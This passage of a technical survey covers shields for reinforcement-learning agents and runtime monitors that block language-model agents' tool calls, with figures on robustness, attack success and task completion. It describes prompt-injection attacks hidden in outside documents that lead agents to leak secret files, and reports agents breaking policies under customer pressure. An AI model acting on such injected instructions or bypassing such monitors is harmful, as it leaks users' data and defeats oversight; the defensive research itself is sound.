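A designer who has to estimate a shield's probabilities from data can build the uncertainty into the shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this robust shielding. They sample each action in each state many times and compute an interval for every transition probability. This gives a robust MDP, which has a set of possible probabilities for each action instead of exact values. The shield keeps the risk below the limit for all probabilities in these sets.

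The shield works with risk budgets, as in the version for known models, but uses the worst case. For the courier with a 5% crash limit, if $u$ is the upper end of the interval for the ledge's crash probability, the probability $x$ of taking the ledge must satisfy

$$u\,x \leq 0.05.$$

The table shows what this allows after different amounts of data, assuming the designer already knows the road is safe. It uses 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use.

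| Sampled ledge trips | Crashes | Interval for the crash probability | Highest allowed $x$ | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0–31% | 16% | 8.16 |
| 100 | 10 | 5–18% | 28% | 8.28 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8–12% | 42% | 8.42 |
| Exact value known | – | 10% | 50% | 8.50 |

The top row shows why a simple estimate isn't enough. After ten trips without a crash, the estimated risk is 0. A shield that uses this estimate lets the courier take the ledge every time, and the courier then crashes on 10% of deliveries, twice the limit.

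The robust guarantee holds only if every interval contains the true probability. With more transitions, each interval has to be wider to keep the overall confidence at 95%. If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, no number of safe trips can rule out a small risk of crashing, even on the road. In that case, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 trips without a crash would rule out crashes on the road with 95% confidence.

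They also bound how much return the robust shield can cost, compared with the best safe policy. For discounted tasks, the bound is

$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_\beta + \gamma^T + \frac{T\eta + D}{\kappa + T\eta + D}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the largest possible reward per step and $T$ is whatever number of steps makes the bound smallest. The loss has three sources:

- **Approximate risk values.** The shield uses an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because computing the exact value may take too long. This adds $\epsilon_\beta$, which shrinks with more computation.
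- **Errors in the learned model.** Here $\eta$ is the largest distance between the true probabilities and any in the learned set, and $D$ is the resulting error in the lowest achievable risk. Their effect depends on $\kappa$, the margin by which some policy stays below the risk limit even in the worst case.
- **A switch to safer behaviour.** The proof uses a policy that imitates the best safe policy for $T$ steps and then changes to a safer one, which costs at most the rewards after that point. This adds $\gamma^T$.

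The bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.001$, $\kappa = 0.05$ and no other errors, it is about 90% of the largest possible difference between two policies' returns. Making $\eta$ a hundred times smaller lowers the bound to about 9% but takes roughly ten thousand times as many samples.

The shields did much better than this in tests on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pac-Man*. With up to 20,000 samples for each action in each state, the robust shields met their safety thresholds, and their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from simple estimates often missed the thresholds when samples were scarce, though their rewards tended to be high. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the threshold. Each safety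 evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to measure a small risk precisely.

All the samples came from a simulator, so learning the shield put nobody at risk. But the intervals account only for sampling error. If the simulator is wrong, more samples just narrow the intervals around the wrong probabilities.

### Learning about danger without a simulator

Without a simulator, the data have to come from the agent's own experience, and a strict shield prevents the agent from collecting them. If the courier's shield blocks the ledge because it is untested, the ledge will stay untested. A guided courier can still take the ledge and learn from the result, but it may crash many times before it learns to avoid it.

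A small risk limit allows some learning. Before any tests, the worst case for the ledge is a certain crash, so $u = 1$. A robust shield with a 5% limit would still let the courier take the ledge on one delivery in twenty, which a shield that only allows or forbids whole actions can't do.

The adaptive shield from the gravity and crossroads tests updates its estimates with every action the agent takes. But while it blocks an action, it gets new data on that action only from the 5% of the agent's choices that are random and bypass the shield. A courier that explored this way would take the ledge on 2.5% of deliveries and crash on one delivery in 400. Collecting 100 trips along the ledge would take about 4,000 deliveries and cause about ten crashes, and the crash probability could still be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If the ledge were actually safe, these trips would cause no crashes, but the designer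 can't know that in advance.

The adaptive shield can also use its uncertain estimates optimistically. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it until the data show that it is too dangerous. The robust shield didn't always lead to safer final policies. In an aircraft task, the agent had to keep its distance from another plane that changed altitude at random. It found an imperfect route early and gathered more data there, so that route soon looked safer than the untested ones. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

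*ProSh* learns to estimate the lowest cost that the agent can still achieve after each action, where costs stand for safety violations. To improve these estimates, some training episodes begin with the shielded policy and then switch to a backup policy that tries to keep costs low. This provides data on how well the agent can recover from where it is. If the largest error in the estimates is $\Delta$ and the agent starts with a sufficient budget $x_0$, its expected discounted cost is at most

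$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound and an error of 0.1 adds 20. The experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so the guarantee means little until the estimates are very accurate. The agent can start with a budget below the limit to leave a margin, but it doesn't know $\Delta$ and so can't tell how large a margin it needs. The paper also proves that the shield allows nearly optimal behaviour, but only in environments without randomness.

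Results from six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, were better than the bound implies. In two tasks with a speed limit, the agent stayed within its cost limit throughout training. In two tasks where it had to drive in circles without leaving an area, it stayed within the cost limit after a short initial period. In two tasks where it had to reach a goal past hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. One competing method was safer in these last two tasks but earned almost no reward.

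Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery-based shield checks whether a backup policy could keep the agent safe after each action. In one of its three modes, the designer supplies the exact probabilities, and the agent is safe from the start. This version earned more reward than a shield with risk budgets in four tasks, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a bomb world. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because declaring budgets gives the agent many more actions to learn about. In the streaming task, however, the measured probability of staying safe was 95.1%, slightly below the required 96%.

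In the second mode, the shield estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience. The guarantee then requires the agent to have tried every action in every state a number of times proportional to

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which any danger must show up, $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error in the risk, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 900 million, and it applies to dangerous actions too. An agent that could safely collect so much data would hardly need a shield. The third mode estimates the risk directly, without a model of the environment, and its guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged.

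In tests with ten runs per task, the two learning modes almost always reached the required safety level, with some shortfalls in larger environments. But these figures cover only the last 100 training episodes, so they leave out earlier violations, when the shield was still learning. For *Seaquest*, Goodall and Belardinelli used a neural network that learns to predict the game, and the shield checked each action by simulating what might follow. The agents earned more reward than agents trained with two competing safe methods, and they rarely broke the rules. Here too, the shield can only be as reliable as the model the agent has learned so far.

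## How do the two approaches apply to language-model agents?

A shield can check a language model's tool calls before they run and guarantee that none of them breaks a formal rule. The guarantee doesn't cover whether someone translated the written policy into that rule correctly, or whether emails and web pages were interpreted correctly, which often takes another language model. Rules can also guide a language model's training, but most theorems about what such training converges to assume a small environment that the agent can explore repeatedly.

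### What changes when actions are text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program turns the model into an agent by scanning this text for tool calls, such as a request to book a flight, running them, and adding the results to the model's input.

Suppose a language-model agent dispatches the courier. It can send the courier along the ledge by telling the dispatch tool to use "the ledge", by asking for "the short way", or by emailing a colleague who then gives the order. A shield that recognizes only the first of these doesn't keep the courier off the ledge. There is also no transition function, because nobody can list everything a customer or a website might send back, let alone the probability of each reply. And since the state includes the whole conversation so far, the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice.

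Most defences therefore don't compute a winning region. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), those developers ship mostly apply simple rules to one call or prompt at a time.

### Rules for tool calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules that constrain language-model agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to test and a response. Before a robot pours water, for example, a program tests whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't.

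In simulated household tasks, these rules prevented every hazard in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They also stopped over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the figures measure how well rules work against dangers the designer already knows. When a language model wrote the rules from a tenth of the cases, its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code and 71% of the household hazards.

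Other rules depend on earlier calls. A shop may require its agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate such rules into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the run could still satisfy the rule if that call were made. If not, the model must generate a different call. They prove that every approved call passes this test and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rule.

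The proof needs no model of the environment, because the rules can't refer to results that haven't arrived yet. A designer therefore can't write "never crash" and would have to write "never take the ledge" instead. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error state, for example when a rule requires the agent to close a file it has opened and the agent stops before doing so.

The table shows results from simulated customer service. "Success" means that the agent completed the task without breaking the policy.

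| Agent and task | Followed policy, no shield | Followed policy, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

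The theorem predicts the 100% figures. The gains in success are harder to interpret, because a task completed by breaking the policy counts as a failure. The shield may have prevented some of those completions, and this measure wouldn't show it.

The results without a shield also show that a written rule in the prompt guides an agent only imperfectly. When simulated customers pushed for something the retail policy forbids, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of cases without a shield, even though its prompt contained the policy, and in none with the shield. Newer models may follow such prompts more reliably, but a prompt can't guarantee that they will.

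Sometimes the order of calls isn't enough to tell whether an action is harmful. Suppose an agent reads a document from outside the company, then a secret file, and then emails an outsider. The document may contain hidden instructions to leak the file. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) record which earlier events each action may depend on, and block an email to an outsider if it depends on both untrusted and secret material. In five trials, an agent whose prompt told it not to leak data leaked it every time, and agents under this rule never did. The guarantee holds if every relevant action passes through the monitor that enforces the rule and the recorded facts are correct.

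To be safe, the monitor treats whatever the model writes as dependent on everything it has read, so once the agent has read both documents, the rule blocks even a harmless email to an outsider. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with attacks hidden in the material that agents read, a policy that tracks dependencies reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. In airline customer service, by contrast, enforcing the company's rules raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5%, presumably because many of the blocked tool calls were mistakes.

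### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent whose tool call is blocked may propose the same call again. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) saw this with several earlier methods in *MENTOR*, so their shield also gives the agent advice. It comes closest to the shields for finite environments, because it computes its decisions from a game in which the agent picks a tool and the environment picks a type of result.

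In their example, a company manual requires the agent to check the distance of a trip before booking it:

$$\neg\,\mathit{book}\;\,\mathbf{W}\;\,\mathit{checked}.$$

The operator $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", forbids booking before the check but doesn't require the check to happen. A separate formula, $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{booked}$, makes booking a duty. The shield blocks any call that would leave the agent unable to guarantee compliance, and it recommends calls that bring an unfulfilled duty closer to completion. A solver checks conditions on the calls' arguments, such as whether the trip qualifies for business class. The agent can't finish with an unfulfilled duty unless it reaches a limit on calls, so a duty may go unfulfilled.

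The advice can reach the agent as text after each call. If the designer has access to the model's token probabilities, the shield can also block tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and make tokens that lead to recommended calls more likely. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which all five runs succeeded, in two areas of the AgentOrca benchmark.

| Agent | Bank, no shield | Bank, text | Bank, tokens | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, text | Healthcare, tokens |
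|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 43 | 0 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 63 | 23 | 92 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 67 | 15 | 82 | 74 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 84 | 87 | 92 | 90 |

The weakest agent gained the most and the strongest gained the least. Text alone worked better than changing the tokens on this benchmark, though on another, Llama 3.1 sometimes gained little from text but improved with the token method.

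### From a written policy to a formal rule

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that all these guarantees assume a correct formal policy, and a language model often translates the policy into logic. In Anand and colleagues' method, one model writes the formulas, a second writes test cases from the manual, and a third settles disagreements. Agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the formulas are right. Compliance dropped when weaker models did these tasks. Another model labels requests and tool results while the agent runs, and it can mislabel them.

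A proof can also cover less than it seems to. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy as a Python function, along with a contract specifying what the function must do. A verifier then proves that the function fulfils the contract. The proof doesn't cover the contract itself or the arguments the function receives at run time, and both come from a language model. For example, a function may provably reject every email marked "external", but if the model marks an outsider's address as internal, the email still goes out.

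On a benchmark of attacks against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method reduced the attack success rate from 51.9% to 0. The rate had already reached 0 before the researchers added formal verification, so the test doesn't show what the proof contributes. Using a language model to judge each action also stopped all attacks, but agents completed only 40.2% of their tasks, compared with 63.3% under the verified policy. Task completion also depended on how the system responded to a violation. Agents completed 38.1% of tasks when the system only blocked the action. They completed 62.1% when it instead explained the violation and asked for a new plan, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. The verified policy reached 63.3% by both stopping the tool call and explaining the violation.

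*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) weights the translated rules instead of treating them as absolute, because some may be wrong or unimportant. A language model extracts the LTL rules from policy documents, and the system learns a weight for each rule from data. The system compares the score of taking an action with the score of not taking it, and allows the action if the difference is within a set tolerance. An action that breaks only a low-weight rule can therefore pass. In tests, the system detected 90.1% of rule violations with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

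Generic rules can cause many more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) notes that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied temporal rules to recorded runs, and the generic rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Masking is not conditioning

Changing token probabilities to enforce a rule is a form of constrained decoding. Before the model writes each token, a checker finds the tokens that would make a valid completion impossible and sets their probability to 0, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains. The rule is often a grammar, such as one that ensures a program can read every tool call. This works like a pre-shield without an opponent, because the model itself writes every token.

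Masked text is valid if it ends, but masking can keep a model writing forever. For example, the model can keep opening brackets because the mask allows any bracket that could still be closed later. For tool calls, a mask may also miss forbidden combinations of arguments. Anand and colleagues mask each argument separately, so they still check the complete call before running it.

Masking also changes which valid texts the model tends to write. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin with either of two openings. Left to itself, it would complete the first one validly 1% of the time and the second one always. Masking allows both openings, so each keeps its probability of 50%. If the model instead wrote freely and a program kept only the valid texts, the first opening would account for

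$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.01}{0.5 \cdot 0.01 + 0.5 \cdot 1} \approx 1\%$$

of them. This is what it means to condition the model on the rule. Any two valid texts then keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model, which *AdapTrack* (2025) sets as its goal.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros, while a string that starts with 1 may continue in any way. That leaves 17 valid strings. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should write each valid one with probability 1/17, but with masking it writes 00000 half the time.

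Both methods produce only valid text, so they differ in quality. Suppose the text can open in two ways, and the first is a tool call that needs a permit number, which the model seldom knows. If the model starts the call, masking can force it to write something in the right format, which may be a made-up number. Conditioning would mostly lead the model to the other opening.

### Correcting the probabilities

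To condition exactly, a program would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model's own continuation ends up valid. If $p(u)$ is this chance after the text $u$, the corrected probability of the next token $a$ is

$$P(a \mid u)\,\frac{p(ua)}{p(u)}.$$

Yang and colleagues' soft filter has the same form as this correction, but uses the probability that an action is safe instead of $p(ua)$. Unlike the filter, the correction leaves no risk of invalid text, because a finished text is either valid or not.

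The difficulty is computing $p$. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that this type of calculation is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle), even when the rule only requires the text to end at a certain length. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) makes the calculation tractable for rules written as finite automata by using a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text.

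Park and colleagues called the goal "grammar-aligned" decoding in 2024 and proposed estimating $p$ from experience. Their method, as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes it, starts with masking and subtracts the probability of each dead end it finds. In the example with two openings, it would start by treating both as certain to succeed. After finding dead ends that make up half of the first opening's continuations, it would lower that opening's probability from 50% to

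$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.5}{0.5 \cdot 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot 1} \approx 33\%.$$

The estimate approaches the correct 1%, but in practice it can take thousands of samples to start converging.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write invalid texts and discards them. It also records every invalid next token along the way, so that the model never repeats an invalid continuation. All other texts keep their relative probabilities, so the accepted texts follow the conditioned distribution exactly, starting with the first. In tests that generated database commands, a simpler method of this kind still rejected over 99% of texts after 1,000 samples, while this one rejected 70–95% after 100.

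The savings grow with the number of texts generated from the same prompt. But an agent's prompt changes after every tool call, so the agent would have to start a new record each time. An agent can also discard an email only before sending it.

Masking can be useful even with distorted probabilities. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a constraint helps small models more than large ones when it matches the code the user wants.

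### Training under rules

Training can correct some of the distortion. *GrammarRL* (2026) treats the masked model as the policy in reinforcement learning. The model writes several texts under a grammar, and each complete text gets a reward. The update changes the model based on these rewards, with an extra term that keeps it close to the original. If an opening leads to poor completions, training can make it less likely. As with other masks, the model may still need the grammar mask after training.

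A designer could also guide the agent by replacing the mask with a reward that depends partly on a formal checker's verdict. As with the courier's crash penalty, the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains from a violation. It must be larger if the checker misses some violations, and it can't discourage violations that the checker never recognizes. For example, if each completed booking earns a reward of 1 and skipping a required check raises the completion rate from 70% to 80%, the penalty must be more than 0.1 with a perfect checker and more than 0.2 with one that finds half of the violations.

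### Which theorems still apply?

The results that carry over are mostly those that don't depend on how the agent learns or on visiting every state.

| Result for finite environments | Status for language-model agents |
|---|---|
| A correct shield keeps any agent within the rule | Holds if every call passes through the shield and its rules, labels and model of possible results are right |
| A shield can be the least restrictive one | Holds only relative to the designer's simplified model |
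| The policy gradient computed with a mask is correct for the masked policy | Holds, because token probabilities also come from a softmax |
| Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies | Holds if the potential depends only on the history and is 0 at the end |
| Q-learning under a fixed shield converges to the best allowed policy | Lacks its assumptions, because the agent can't try every action in every state again and again |
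| Risk budgets keep the total risk below a limit | Lacks the transition probabilities |
| A suitable reward makes the optimal policy the one most likely to satisfy an LTL rule | Lacks a finite set of states, and training may not reach the optimum |
| No fixed amount of training is enough for most LTL rules | Holds, because the possible environments include the simple ones in the proof |

Oh and colleagues' theorem says that a perfect filter lowers the agent's performance no more than the rule requires, even with infinitely many states. But it assumes that the exact set of safe states is known and that the environment never changes, and neither is true for an agent that deals with customers and websites. The benchmarks don't show whether a shield lowers such an agent's performance more than the rule requires, because they compare agents with and without a shield, and nobody knows how well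 the best safe policy would do on the same tasks.
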